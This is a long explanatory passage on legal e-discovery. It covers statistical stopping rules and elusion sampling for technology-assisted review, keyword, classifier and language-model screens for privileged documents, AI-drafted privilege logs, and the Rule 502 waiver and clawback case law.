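Many teams end a CAL review only when a random sample of the unread documents contains no responsive ones. If the sample does contain some, the team adds it to the training data, reviews more documents and tests again. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, explain that repeating the test until a sample passes biases the result, because the review is more likely to stop when a sample happens to contain unusually few responsive documents.

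If elusion is 1%, a single sample of 300 has about a 5% chance of containing no responsive documents. Suppose the team tests five times, and the extra review between tests barely changes elusion:

chance of passing at least once = 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

The team would still report 95% confidence that elusion is no more than 1%, although a review at that limit had almost a one-in-four chance of passing. With ten tests, the chance is about 40%. This can happen without dishonesty, because each decision to keep reviewing is sensible. The mistake is to treat the last test as if it were the only one.

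Checking one sample repeatedly can cause the same problem. Lewis and colleagues describe a common rule in which the team labels a random sample at the start and stops as soon as the review has found the target share of the sample's responsive documents. In their simplest example, every document is responsive and the target is 50% recall. With ten documents in the sample, the team stops after finding the fifth of them. On average, true recall at that point is 5/11, or about 45%. A larger sample brings the average closer to 50%, but recall will still fall short in many reviews.

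One remedy is to fix the number of tests in advance and make each one stricter. A team that allows up to five tests and wants no more than a 5% chance of wrongly passing overall can limit each test to a 1% chance. To pass a test, it then needs a sample of 459 documents with no responsive ones, instead of about 300.

Lewis and colleagues propose a stopping rule that needs only one sample. Before the review, lawyers label randomly drawn documents until they have a chosen number of responsive ones. They then calculate how many of those the review must find before it can stop. For a target of 80% recall with 95% confidence, the numbers are:

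| Responsive documents in the sample | Review can stop after finding | Share of the sample found | Documents to read for the sample at 2% richness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 100% | 700 |
| 30 | 28 | 93% | 1,500 |
| 50 | 45 | 90% | 2,500 |
| 158 | 135 | 85% | 7,900 |
| 457 | 380 | 83% | 22,850 |

The first row shows why the rule works. If the review has found less than 80% of the responsive documents, the chance that it has found all 14 in the sample is below 0.8¹⁴, or about 4.4%. The team can check its progress after every batch without weakening the guarantee, because it fixed the stopping point before the review began. The rule also works no matter how the reviewers choose which documents to read.

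Using the smallest sample saves on sampling but usually makes the whole review more expensive. That sample has only 14 responsive documents, and to find them all, reviewers may have to read far down the ranking, where responsive documents are rare. Lewis and colleagues simulated 100 reviews for each of several sample sizes. For one category of documents, the most expensive review with 14 responsive documents in the sample cost 14 times as much as the most expensive review with 30.

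If a reader wrongly marks even one irrelevant document responsive, the team may also have to read most of the collection before the fourteenth "responsive" document appears. The rule assumes that the labels in the sample are correct and that the collection is complete at the start. If files from the Spanish factory arrive halfway through, the guarantee doesn't cover them.

Other rules estimate recall from how the review progresses. The method in *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*, by the same three researchers, models how many relevant documents remain and stops the review once the estimate is stable. It came closest to the target recall among the rules they tested, but it offers no comparable guarantee because a model can be wrong about a particular collection.

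Generative AI usually labels the whole collection in one run, so the team doesn't have to choose when to stop. But a team that keeps adjusting its cutoff until a sample passes has the same problem. Lewis and colleagues say their rule can also set a cutoff for a ranked collection. A tool that sorts documents into only three or four grades may not offer a cutoff close to the one the rule requires.

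### Is an elusion sample enough?

The argument over elusion grew out of an earlier dispute about whether lawyers need to measure each review at all. Grossman and Cormack argued that, under certain conditions, lawyers could rely on scientific studies of a method instead of measuring every review, which is burdensome and can mislead. Roitblat replied in *Daubert, Rule 26(g) and the eDiscovery Turkey* that a method that does well in studies may not do well in a particular review, just as a turkey cooked well in the laboratory may not taste good from your own kitchen. He also thought Grossman and Cormack overstated the burden. An elusion sample is the cheapest such measurement. Lewis and colleagues cite Roitblat's work both for elusion and for the test that accepts a review if the sample contains no responsive documents.

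Roitblat's later work gives a reason to accept a modest check. He distinguishes documents from the information in them, since a review can miss many documents without missing any facts. If a review has found 50,000 responsive documents and none mentions a certain topic, the rule of three implies that the topic probably appears in no more than 0.006% of responsive documents. At 80% recall, the review would have missed 12,500 responsive documents, and there is a 53% chance that at least one contains a topic that rare. Roitblat multiplies this by the 5% chance that such a topic would be absent from the first 50,000 and gets 2.6%. At 50% recall, the result is 4.75%. He concludes that there is less than a 5% chance of finding "even one more piece of significant unique information".

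He also tested the idea on nearly 12 million web pages that a commercial system had sorted into 64 topics. In 95% of 2,000 random orderings, every topic appeared within the first 18.4% of the pages. In a smaller collection, two machine-learning methods each found about 80% of the relevant messages, and those messages covered all 100 topics.

EDRM's *FOMO and eDiscovery* (2019), written from a producing party's perspective, goes further and claims that the unflagged set rarely if ever contains anything significant. Roitblat's calculation doesn't support that. The 2.6% applies to one topic that appears, on average, in about four of the 62,500 responsive documents. If there are 100 topics that rare, we would expect the review to miss two or three. And if only one document records a fact, the chance of missing it equals the share of responsive documents that the review missed, which is 20% at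 80% recall. In the web collection, by contrast, even the rarest topic appeared on about 17 pages.

The argument also assumes that the missed documents resemble the found ones. If the AI failed on Spanish documents, facts that appear only in Spanish are much more likely to be missing. Roitblat acknowledges that he models how common a topic is, not how important it is. He also cites the 1985 experiment as a sign that 20% recall may have given the lawyers all the information they needed, but their satisfaction is weak evidence because they thought they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents.

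Grossman and Cormack's strongest objection is that an elusion sample measures only part of the process. In a 2024 study with O'Halloran and others, which Forrest quotes, they call it "pure fiction" to assume that every document marked relevant on the first pass was coded correctly. The objection also weakens Roitblat's case, because his calculation in *FOMO* (2021) starts from recall, which he assumes the parties have estimated from a validation set or by some other method. Elusion alone can't supply that estimate. Lee and Podolny, in *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown*, likewise advise lawyers to interpret elusion alongside other measures.

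Roitblat's case for testing is the stronger one, because lawyers can't learn from studies of a method whether their new prompt works on their own files. Even Grossman and Cormack accept that a sample of 385 or 2,400 documents may reveal a major failure, though it can't guarantee success.

An elusion sample is enough for a final check only if the lawyers have a reliable count of what the review found, nobody removed responsive documents at an earlier stage, and people rejected few of the documents they read. Otherwise, it is better to sample the whole original collection, including everything the filters removed, and to run targeted searches for the most important documents.

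## How does AI identify privileged documents, and how well?

Reviewers can usually tell whether a document is responsive by reading it. Privilege also depends on who the people were, why they wrote and who else received the message, and the document may not show any of this. Privilege can cover even a two-line note between salespeople, and a "privileged and confidential" heading does not guarantee protection.

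This may be one reason the work is slow. Vinjumur's *Evaluating Expertise and Sample Bias Effects for Privilege Classification in E-Discovery* cites a study in which 225 lawyers reviewing for both responsiveness and privilege averaged 14.8 documents an hour. McQuillen and McCann give a rate of 40 to 70 an hour for human review in general.

### Four difficult documents

Suppose the refrigeration maker's in-house lawyer tells the head of production to drop the compressor supplier because it delivers late and a rival is cheaper. This is commercial advice, so it probably isn't privileged even though it comes from a lawyer. If she adds that the late deliveries entitle the company to end the contract, that sentence is legal advice and a reviewer would redact it.

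The head of production later writes to the sales director: "We don't have to warn anyone unless it's a safety risk. Keep this between us." He is passing on the lawyer's answer to the engineer's question, and the sales director needs it for his work, so the message is probably privileged. But it names no lawyer and contains no legal terms, so a reviewer who hasn't seen the lawyer's answer would have little reason to flag it as privileged.

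The engineer forwards the lawyer's answer to the compressor supplier, so the company has probably lost the privilege in the forwarded copy. The result could be different if he had sent it to an outside specialist who was helping the lawyer understand the fault, because Vinjumur's list of "privileged persons" includes representatives who assist a lawyer in giving advice. Both recipients would have outside email addresses, so an outside address alone doesn't show whether the privilege was lost. The company may also have lost the privilege in the lawyer's original message, which is still in the engineer's inbox and doesn't show that he forwarded it.

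Finally, the engineer asks a public chatbot whether he could be personally liable for the faulty units, and saves the answer. Two federal courts ruled on this kind of material in February 2026. In *United States v. Heppner*, a former chief executive charged with fraud had used a public AI tool to prepare 31 documents about his case. Judge Jed Rakoff in New York held that neither attorney-client privilege nor the work product doctrine protected them. As DLA Piper's *Are AI-generated documents protected from discovery* (2026) explains, the tool was not a lawyer, its privacy policy allowed disclosure to third parties, and no lawyer had told Heppner to use it. Sending the documents to his lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged. The judge left open whether the result might change if a lawyer had directed the work.

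In the employment lawsuit *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a magistrate judge in Michigan refused to make a self-represented plaintiff hand over records of using ChatGPT for the case. According to Morgan Lewis' *When AI Meets Privilege* (2026), the court treated the records as work product, and a party loses that protection only by disclosing the material to an opponent or making such disclosure likely. The court also declined to order a separate privilege log for the AI material.

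Sidley's *Generative AI and Privilege* (2026) reads both rulings as ordinary applications of existing law. That is right for attorney-client privilege, but the judges disagreed about work product. Morgan Lewis points out that Rakoff looked for a lawyer's strategy or direction, whereas the civil rule also protects material that a party prepares for itself. A reviewer who finds the engineer's chat would therefore need to know which version of the tool he used, what its terms allowed, whether he expected litigation and whether a lawyer had asked him to use it, and may not find any of this in the chat itself.

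### Searching for names and keywords

The traditional privilege screen searches for lawyers' names, law firms' email domains and words such as "attorney" or "privileged", and lawyers read the documents that contain any of them. In the maker's case, the screen would flag the in-house lawyer's commercial advice, which isn't privileged, and miss the head of production's message, which probably is. It would also flag the forwarded thread, but it couldn't distinguish the supplier from the specialist.

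Gronvall, Keeling and colleagues tested a keyword screen on 8,715,165 documents from a real legal matter in *An Empirical Study of the Application of Machine Learning and Keyword Terms* (2019). Lawyers had already labelled every document and marked 536,788 of them privileged. The screen used more than 5,500 terms and returned about 2.5 million documents, with 94.74% recall and 20.39% precision.

The recall is high, but the missed 5.26% comes to about 28,000 privileged documents. The lawyers would also have had to read nearly two million documents that weren't privileged. Because the study treats the lawyers' labels as correct, a privileged document they failed to recognise does not count as a miss.

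A long list of search terms doesn't necessarily make a good privilege screen. Nearly a third of the terms had a precision below 1%, and together those terms found only about 1% of the privileged documents. Lawyers tend to consider "counsel" and its variants too broad, but 52% of the documents containing them were privileged. Keeling (2019), which used documents and term lists from real matters, likewise found that some supposedly imprecise terms worked well and some popular ones didn't.

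Screens flag some documents that aren't privileged. A search for words beginning with "priv" also returns "private", a lawyer called Smith shares a name with other employees, and many companies add a confidentiality notice to every email. Screens also miss privileged documents when the list is incomplete. In another matter that Gronvall and colleagues describe, the legal team had left one law firm off a carefully checked list, and a trained model found more than 100 privileged documents that the screen had missed.

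A complete register of lawyers would help identify privileged documents. *Privileged Data within Digital Evidence* (2017) describes one in the Netherlands, where the law has required lawyers to register their telephone numbers centrally since September 2011. When investigators tap a phone, the recording system automatically removes calls to or from those numbers. A company has no such list of every lawyer who has advised it, and even a perfect list wouldn't show whether a particular email contained legal advice.

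### Classifiers trained on lawyers' labels

A classifier like those used in TAR can also learn from privilege labels and find privileged documents that contain none of the listed names or terms. Gronvall and colleagues trained one on about 14,600 documents and compared it with the keyword list. To make the comparison fairer, they ranked the keywords by their precision on a training set.

When half the documents each method flagged were privileged, the classifier found 57% of the privileged documents and the keywords found 47%. But lawyers usually want much higher recall for privilege. At about 95% recall, the classifier's precision was only 10%, less than half that of the keyword list. To reach that recall with the classifier alone, lawyers would have had to read about five million documents, twice as many as the keywords returned.

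The classifier was more useful as a second check on the keyword search. When it was set to find 75% of privileged documents, it found 11,090 that contained none of the keywords. Lawyers would have had to read 89,687 additional documents to find them, which would take about 1,800 hours at 50 documents an hour. Using both methods would have raised recall from 94.7% to about 96.8%, but would still have missed about 17,000 privileged documents.

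Classifiers struggle partly because the privileged part of a long document may be a single sentence. To address this, Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues (2021), in *CNN Application in Detection of Privileged Documents in Legal Document Review*, trained models on only the words around a keyword. A model could learn, for instance, that "legal" in a confidentiality notice is usually weak evidence of privilege. The table shows their results for "legal" in three real matters. Recall here covers only the privileged documents that contain that word.

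| | Matter A | Matter B | Matter C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents in the collection | 360,531 | 397,289 | 8,715,165 |
| Share of the collection that is privileged | 13.0% | 3.6% | 6.2% |
| Precision of the keyword alone | 29% | 7% | 36% |
| Precision with the model, at 90% recall | 82% | 13% | 76% |
| Reading saved, at 90% recall | 68% | 55% | 58% |

The models removed many false alarms but also lost some privileged documents that the keyword had caught. In matter A, the model would drop roughly 3,600 of these documents at 90% recall, although other keywords might catch some of them. In matter B, precision was only 13% even with the model. Matter C has the same document counts as the collection in the 2019 study, so the two papers together cover three matters, not four.

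Classifiers can also learn from the people in a message. Vinjumur worked with Enron emails that reviewers had labelled in 2010 for TREC, the search-technology tests described earlier. Reviewers judged 6,766 families (emails with their attachments). When two reviewers independently judged 730 of these, they disagreed on 76. In *Assessing the reliability and reusability of an E-discovery privilege test collection*, Vinjumur, Oard and Paik (2014) examined whether researchers could rely on this collection for later tests.

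Vinjumur then built one set of classifiers from the network of senders and recipients, another from the words, and a third from both. The network classifiers rated an email as more likely to be privileged if its sender and recipients often took part in privileged exchanges. The test set had only 252 families, so the confidence intervals were wide. The clearest result was that classifiers trained on a random selection of ordinary reviewers' labels had higher recall than those trained on a selection weighted toward disputed documents.

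Even identifying the people in the emails was difficult. One Enron employee appeared as "Mark Taylor" and under two email addresses at different domains. Vinjumur's matching program identified individuals with about 83% accuracy, and its mistakes were more often false matches than missed ones. When a false match merges a lawyer with someone else, a privilege classifier will learn incorrect patterns from both people's emails.

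Information about people also helped human reviewers. In a later experiment, described in *Predictive Coding Techniques with Manual Review to Identify Privileged Documents in E-Discovery*, Vinjumur (2018) gave lawyers two versions of a review screen, one with automatic notes on features such as people's roles and words that suggested privilege. The notes significantly improved the lawyers' recall but did not measurably change their speed. Features relating to people were particularly important.

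Lawyers at Reed Smith describe using a classifier in a case with tens of millions of documents, hundreds of thousands of them privileged. They trained it on documents they already knew to be privileged and sent the highest-scoring ones straight to specialist reviewers, skipping the earlier rounds. Other reviewers could see each document's score as they worked. Before production, the team looked for high-scoring documents that reviewers had cleared. A classifier suits this last step well because it can catch a privileged document before it goes out, and a false alarm only leads to a second look.

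### Language models with a map of people and firms

A large language model can distinguish a lawyer's view on delivery times from her view on contract law without learning from thousands of labelled examples. But it can't determine from an email address whether the recipient is the company's lawyer, its opponent's lawyer or a supplier. Some tools therefore give the model an entity map, which lists the people and organisations in the documents and how each affects privilege.

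In the maker's case, an email's privilege claim would be supported by the presence of the in-house lawyer or the company's outside firm, but defeated by the presence of the supermarket's lawyers or the compressor supplier. The specialist helping the lawyer is harder to classify. If he had sold parts to the company before the lawyer hired him, a map with one role for each name would misclassify some of his emails. The team would have to record the date his role changed or have a person review his emails.

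Arnold & Porter describes using this approach on roughly 500,000 documents in an antitrust case, with Relativity's aiR for Privilege, a separate product from the tool in the earlier accuracy studies. The lawyers had to decide whether each law firm, lawyer and third party was aligned with the client or adverse to it, and whether its presence supported privilege, broke it or made no difference. Some of these decisions required research in the documents. The lawyers didn't have to write a prompt, but one lawyer at the firm spent close to two weeks on this map of relationships, about as long as an expert would have needed to train a TAR model.

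The tool gave each document an overall prediction, a category and reasons. The lawyer who wrote the account made little use of the reasons but found the categories very helpful for deciding what to check first. Three categories needed fuller human review: messages to or from a lawyer with no apparent legal advice, documents with legal jargon but no apparent lawyer, and documents whose status the tool marked as unclear. The in-house lawyer's comments about late deliveries belong in the first category.

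The tool flagged documents broadly because Relativity designed it to favour recall, according to the company's *Prioritize documents for review*. The firm's lawyers therefore had to do a lot of checking, partly by sampling both the documents it marked privileged and those it didn't. Even so, the firm estimates that it saved about 75% of the cost of having contract lawyers read everything.

The 75% saving is measured against reading every document, so it doesn't show that the language model beat an ordinary keyword screen. In the 8.7-million-document matter, the keyword list returned 29% of the collection, so it would have spared lawyers 71% of the reading by itself. The comparison is rough because reading and cost aren't the same thing and the two collections differed. The language model may have been more accurate than a keyword screen, but Arnold & Porter reports neither recall nor precision.

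The map was probably a small part of the remaining cost. Preparing it took a lawyer two weeks, or about 80 hours, while reading 500,000 documents at 50 an hour takes 10,000 hours. Even if the firm's lawyer cost ten times as much per hour as a contract reviewer, the map would have cost 8% as much as reading everything. Software charges and human checks would account for most of the rest. Relativity charges for each document, so Arnold & Porter warns that the tool may not pay for itself on a very large collection or one that needs extensive checking. On a very small one, preparing the map may cost more than it saves. The firm suggests a vendor's trained classifier could be cheaper for teams that don't need reasons for each prediction.

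Software can help build the map. Relativity's *IntrepidX Cuts $46,800 in Privilege Review Costs*, a customer story the company uses for marketing, credits the tool with finding 349 lawyers the case team hadn't known about. A company can reuse much of its map in its next case if someone updates it when people change jobs.

A good map would help with the email to the supplier, but not with the head of production's message, because no lawyer sent or received it. The model would have to connect that message with the lawyer's earlier answer. A map also wouldn't settle the status of the engineer's chat, which depends on the chatbot's terms and on whether a lawyer asked for the work.

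Language models can also be inconsistent. Relativity's *Privilege results fields* warns that two copies of the same document may get slightly different results, usually in neighbouring categories. Withholding one copy is pointless if the opposing party receives the other. Teams can group exact duplicates and apply one decision to all of them, but the same paragraph may also appear in dozens of email threads that aren't exact duplicates. ComplexDiscovery's *Defensible by Design* (2026) covers an industry panel that year at which nobody had a complete solution to inconsistent redactions.

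### How strong is the evidence?

The most detailed recent experiment concerns a different privilege, deliberative process, which lets US government agencies withhold opinions and recommendations that officials wrote before the agency made a decision. In *To Redact, or not to Redact?*, Larooij and Graus (2026) tested two language models on 4,502 sentences from Clinton White House documents. Expert reviewers had marked 1,291 of these sentences, or 29%, as deliberative.

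Larooij and Graus tried eight ways of prompting each of two models. Qwen3.5 9B was small enough to run on an agency's own computer, so officials wouldn't have to send unreleased documents to an outside company. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a low-cost commercial model. The table compares some of their results with those of BERT, an earlier classifier that other researchers had trained on labelled sentences.

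| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on labelled sentences | 71% | 73% |
| Qwen, simple question | 46% | 71% |
| Qwen, reasoning steps and difficult examples | 80% | 54% |
| Qwen, majority vote of up to three model answers | 40% | 77% |
| Gemini, simple question | 81% | 55% |

With the better prompt, Qwen found about 1,030 of the deliberative sentences and missed about 260. It also flagged about 870 sentences that were not deliberative. The prompt told it to apply the legal test step by step and included examples of sentences it had previously got wrong. Gemini did about as well with a simple question. Both had higher recall than BERT but lower precision, so they would suit a team that would rather do extra reading than miss material.

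Asking the model to check its own work could make its results worse. Larooij and Graus examined 1,538 cases in which a second answer disagreed with the first and a third matched the second. These changes removed 611 false alarms but also 476 correct flags, and recovered only 129 deliberative sentences that the first answer had missed. A second AI opinion may mostly remove flags, including correct ones, so it does not automatically protect privilege.

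The experiment is only a partial guide to attorney-client privilege. The reviewers and the models judged each sentence without considering the rest of the document, which works better for deliberative material because it often has recognisable wording. Among the deliberative sentences that all eight prompts got right, 85% contained first-person words and 75% contained verbs such as "could" or "should", compared with 35% and 17% of the non-deliberative ones. An engineer's "I think we should change supplier" has the same features but isn't privileged in a lawsuit unless he was seeking legal advice. The two models were also chosen for cost, so the results don't show what the most capable ones can do.

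*Exploiting the Randomness of Large Language Models (LLM) in Text Classification Tasks* by Huffman, Zhang and colleagues (2025) is a more direct test. It studies how randomness affects language models when they look for attorney-client privileged documents. Because answers can change between runs, a team could run the tool several times and have lawyers read the documents that get different answers. Three of the five researchers also worked on the 2019 and 2021 studies of keywords and classifiers, so much of the published work comes from overlapping teams.

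Vendors report far better numbers. In *Fortune 100 Telecom Company Cuts Review Time by 80%*, Relativity claims 99% recall and 91% precision for aiR for Privilege on 93,000 documents, and says it caught more than 5,000 privileged documents that human reviewers had missed. Relativity sells the product and chose which customer to publicise. The high precision also contrasts with the broad flagging Arnold & Porter experienced, though the two collections may have differed greatly. If human reviewers did miss that many documents, the human labels in other privilege studies are less reliable than assumed.

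There is very little independent evidence, and nobody appears to have published an independent test that compares a current language model, a good keyword screen and human reviewers on the same attorney-client documents, with several experts deciding the correct answers without seeing the others' labels. A firm that wants to know its tool's recall has to measure it on its own files. If 6% of a collection is privileged, as in the 8.7-million-document matter, lawyers would have to read a random sample of about 6,400 documents to find 385 privileged ones.

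### Drafting the privilege log

For each entry in a privilege log, software can fill in the date, sender and recipients from the file's metadata. A language model can then write a first draft of the required description, such as "Email from chief engineer to in-house lawyer requesting legal advice about contractual obligations". Relativity reports that its tool produced 10,000 of these descriptions overnight for IntrepidX.

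Panellists at Legalweek 2026, a legal technology conference, considered drafting privilege log entries a much safer use of AI than deciding what is privileged. A lawyer has already made the privilege decision, or will confirm it, and can compare the draft with the document. Nirav Shah, a lawyer at The Home Depot, said it was faster and cheaper to have lawyers check a thousand drafts than to write each entry from scratch. Lawyers can also correct a clumsy description later, but a wrong privilege decision can result in the opponent receiving the document. ComplexDiscovery notes that HaystackID, an e-discovery company, sponsored the panel and that one of its executives moderated it.

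The risk is lower, but mistakes can still do damage. If the maker's log described the engineer's email as "asking whether we must warn customers about the failed heat test", it would reveal the question that the privilege protects. A description that is too vague could lead the supermarket to challenge the claim. A draft might also label ordinary business advice "legal advice" because log entries usually use that phrase, and a tired lawyer might approve it.

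Anthony Diana of Reed Smith suggests using the drafts to catch documents that people have wrongly withheld. If the tool can't explain why a document is privileged, the document may not be. This could help with meeting invitations, which Shah says rushed teams withhold simply because a lawyer's name appears. But the test is weak, because language models are good at writing plausible explanations for doubtful claims. It also can't find privileged documents that the team missed, since those never reach the log.

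Shah proposed asking an AI tool to read the finished privilege log as the plaintiff's lawyer would and look for weaknesses, which he said takes minutes. In the maker's case, the tool might find an entry that lists the compressor supplier as a recipient. A lawyer could then find out why the company is claiming privilege over an email it shared with an outsider.

Since December 1, 2025, amended Federal Rule 26(f) has required parties planning discovery to discuss the timing and method of describing withheld documents. Rule 16(b) now expressly allows the judge to include both in the scheduling order. The amendments don't prescribe a format or mention AI. The maker and the supermarket might agree to log routine emails with outside lawyers by category and other withheld documents individually. If they agree before the review starts, the maker's lawyers can set up the tool to draft only the entries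 the agreement requires.

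## What happens when a privileged document is handed over by mistake?

Suppose the refrigeration maker produces its chief engineer's email without redacting his question to the in-house lawyer. The supermarket's lawyers can now see that he asked whether the company had to warn its customers. The maker can demand the email back, which lawyers call a clawback. Whether the email is still privileged depends on how careful the maker was and whether a judge had already signed an order covering such mistakes.

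### Waiver

A party that hands over a privileged document generally waives the privilege, so it can no longer withhold the document or keep the other side from using it. Until 2008, American courts disagreed about whether an accidental disclosure counted as a waiver. A few held that only a deliberate disclosure did, while a few others held that any disclosure did, however careful the party had been. Most looked at whether the party had been careless. In 1989, a federal appeals court held that an accidental disclosure waived the privilege for everything on the same subject.

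Lawyers therefore had reason to check every document before production, whatever it cost. Congress responded in September 2008 with a new rule of evidence, Rule 502, which limits waiver of attorney-client privilege and work product protection.

### The three conditions of Rule 502(b)

Rule 502(b) applies when a party discloses a document in a federal proceeding or to a federal agency. The party keeps its protection in federal and state courts if:

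- the disclosure was inadvertent;
- the party took reasonable steps to prevent it;
- the party promptly took reasonable steps to put it right.

The party claiming the privilege has to prove all three, and failing on one is enough to lose.

Many courts treat a disclosure as inadvertent if the party didn't mean to produce a privileged document. Others also consider how many documents the party reviewed, how it reviewed them and what it did afterwards. Even the simpler test can be hard to meet, as Amazon found in *De Coster v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington. Amazon had withheld three documents, then released them during a second privilege review that involved more than 200 lawyers, and it said reviewers had made mistakes. Judge John Chun found the production intentional because Amazon had told him how carefully it reviewed each document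 but didn't explain how these mistakes happened.

The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *New District Court Ruling Would Effectively Eliminate Clawbacks of Privileged Documents* (2025), reads the decision as holding that a reviewer's coding error is never inadvertent. Chun's ruling was narrower, since he faulted Amazon for giving no explanation. But the criticism has some merit, because evidence that a party was careful can also suggest that it meant to produce the document. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), a business lobby, urged the federal appeals court to step in, and the court declined that June.

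Courts judging whether a party's precautions were reasonable can consider the number of documents, the time available and how many privileged documents the party handed over. The committee that drafted Rule 502 wrote that a party using "advanced analytical software applications and linguistic tools" to screen for privilege may, depending on the circumstances, have taken reasonable steps.

Under the third condition, a party has to follow up obvious signs of a mistake, but it doesn't have to reread its production looking for one. If the supermarket's lawyers quoted the engineer's question in a letter, for example, the maker would have to act quickly.

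### The filter in *United States v. McDermott*

One company lost privilege over about 5,400 documents because of a badly designed filter. Judge Arun Subramanian decided the case, *United States v. McDermott*, in New York on August 10, 2026.

Arena, a group of investment companies, lent Max McDermott $10 million in 2022 for his real estate businesses. It later accused him of misusing the money, sued him in state court and reported him to federal prosecutors. The prosecutors asked Arena for its relevant, unprivileged communications, and in December 2024 Arena voluntarily gave them 22,279 documents.

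Arena had given its outside lawyers a comprehensive list of privilege search terms. Emails between Arena and its opponent, McDermott, could also contain those terms, but they were not confidential from him. The lawyers therefore told their e-discovery vendor to mark a document non-privileged if it contained both a privilege term and one of seven other terms, which included "McDermott", the names of his lawyers and even the name of an Arena lawyer.

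This cleared the emails between the two sides, as intended, but it also cleared emails in which Arena and its own lawyers discussed McDermott. After more than two years of litigation, there were thousands of those. About 1,900 of the documents produced were communications between Arena and the law firm that ran the privilege review. Subramanian thought the problem "should have been obvious".

McDermott's expert, Maura Grossman, who drafted the Broiler Chicken protocol, pointed out that the instruction reversed the usual approach. Lawyers waste time reading harmless documents when a rule for withholding is too broad, but an overly broad rule for clearing documents sends privileged ones to the other side. Arena's lawyers could have reduced the risk by searching for the names only in the address fields of emails.

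The second fault was in quality control. One of Arena's lawyers asked the vendor for 50 of the cleared documents to check quickly, but Arena gave the court no statement from that lawyer that anyone had read them. About 24% of the production was privileged, so a random sample of 50 should have contained about 12 privileged documents, and the chance of it containing none was about one in 900,000. Subramanian concluded that the lawyer either had not done the check or had not been properly trained or supervised.

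Grossman considered 2,400 documents a reasonable sample for this production. A much smaller sample would have exposed this failure, since even 11 random documents had a 95% chance of including a privileged one. But most leaks are smaller. If a sample of 50 contained no privileged documents, then by the rule of three, up to about 6% of the production, or some 1,300 documents, could still be privileged. If a sample of 2,400 contained none, the limit would be about 28 documents.

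Nobody noticed the mistake for over a year. Prosecutors charged McDermott in September 2025 and gave him Arena's documents, as the criminal rules require. He wanted to use eleven of them in a civil case. When prosecutors told Arena this on February 9, 2026, it claimed privilege for the first time, over nine of the eleven. It sent a clawback letter within 24 hours and within three weeks had identified more than 5,400 documents to recover. Subramanian did not decide whether this was prompt enough, because he had already found Arena's precautions inadequate. Nobody disputed that the documents would otherwise have been privileged, but he refused to order McDermott and the government to return or destroy them.

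Arena argued that the leak was only 2.42% of all the documents it had collected. Subramanian measured it against the documents produced, which gave the 24%. He stressed that the percentage doesn't decide the question but can be a sign of poor precautions. The decisions he cited set no safe percentage. One court in 2000 found waiver when about 200 of 70,000 documents, or 0.3%, were privileged. Even a party with a good filter can have to defend it. The 5,500-term keyword list described in the previous section missed only 5% of privileged documents, but those made up about 0.45% of everything it left unflagged.

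Arena also listed the precautions it had taken, including hiring lawyers and a vendor and running privilege searches. Subramanian held that the precautions must be reasonable as a whole. He compared Arena to a skydiver who checks the weather and the fuel but not whether there is a parachute in the pack. Arena also could not excuse itself by blaming its lawyers, since their carelessness can waive the client's privilege.

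Arena's filter used keyword rules rather than generative AI, but the same reasoning applies to both. The maker's lawyers could make the same mistake in a prompt by telling a language model to treat any email that mentions the supermarket's lawyers as not privileged. A court would ask whether they should have foreseen the result and whether anyone competent had checked a sample of what the model cleared, and they couldn't answer either question by citing a vendor's accuracy figures.

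The law firm Steptoe suggests that Arena's rule might have been sensible as an intermediate step for picking out documents to read more closely. The mistake would then have led to extra reading instead of loss of the privilege.

### Failing to test the filter, or to prove it

Courts found waiver for untested searches before Rule 502 existed. Grimm (2008), in *Victor Stanley, Inc. v. Creative Pipe, Inc.*, ruled that Creative Pipe had lost the privilege in 165 electronic documents, some of them communications with its lawyers. The company had searched for privileged material with 70 keywords. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, it did not tell the court what the keywords were or how it had chosen them, and did not show that it had tested the results by sampling.

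Two years later, the new rule did not protect Felman Production, a manufacturer claiming $39 million from its insurers for lost business. In *Mt. Hawley v. Felman*, a magistrate judge accepted that Felman had produced an important email by accident, along with 377 other privileged emails, but still ruled that it had waived privilege. K&L Gates, in *Failure to Test Keywords by Sampling a Prominent Consideration in Court's Finding*, identifies the lack of sampling as a main reason. A district judge upheld the decision in July 2010, citing the "ridiculously high number of irrelevant communications" that Felman had also produced.

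Wilson Aerospace lost a privilege dispute in February 2026 because it couldn't show that it had taken reasonable precautions before handing over its documents. Berman describes the case in *Privilege Waived Because Pre-Production Measures Were Not Shown to Be Reasonable*. Wilson had sued Boeing over trade secrets and delivered 31,393 documents from a hard drive. Six days later, Boeing reported that 181 of them looked privileged. Most of those were in folders called "Lawsuit" and "Lawsuit Research". Wilson took about two weeks to name any specific document it wanted back, and eventually claimed privilege over 576, a little under 2% of the production.

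Wilson's lawyers said they had filtered for lawyers' names and email addresses and for law firms' domains. They made this claim only in their written argument, without evidence, and refused to disclose the search terms, which they claimed were work product. The judge knew of no legal authority for that refusal and noted that basic terms such as "attorney client" or "privilege" would have caught at least 82 of the documents.

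A firm that uses AI to screen for privilege could face the same choice between keeping its prompts secret and proving that its precautions were reasonable. It needs records it is willing to show a judge, including the instructions, the sample and a statement from the person who read the sample.

### What a court order adds

Under Rule 502(d), a federal judge can order that producing a document in a case does not waive privilege in that case or in any other federal or state proceeding. The judge can do this without the parties' agreement, and the order can protect documents no matter how careless the producing party was. It can also allow a "quick peek", in which the other side looks at documents before anyone has reviewed them for privilege.

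A private agreement is weaker because it binds only the parties to it. If the maker and the supermarket agreed to return each other's privileged documents, a restaurant chain suing over the same compressors could still argue that the maker had waived privilege.

| | Rule 502(b) alone | Private agreement | Rule 502(d) order |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the producing party must prove | Inadvertence, reasonable precautions and a prompt response | Whatever the agreement requires | Whatever the order requires, which may exclude any question of care |
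| Who has to respect the protection | Everyone in federal and state proceedings | Only the parties to the agreement | Everyone in federal and state proceedings |

Whether a party can recover a privileged document depends heavily on the wording of the court's order. In the Federal Trade Commission's antitrust case against Amazon, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Regarding Discovery of Electronically Stored Information* (2024) protected documents after any production, "whether inadvertent or otherwise", and stated that Rule 502(b) did not apply. Amazon released documents after a second privilege review and then asked for them back, according to eDiscovery Today's *Two out of Three Clawback Requests Granted for Amazon* (2025). The FTC objected that Amazon had produced them on purpose, but Judge Chun let Amazon recover them.

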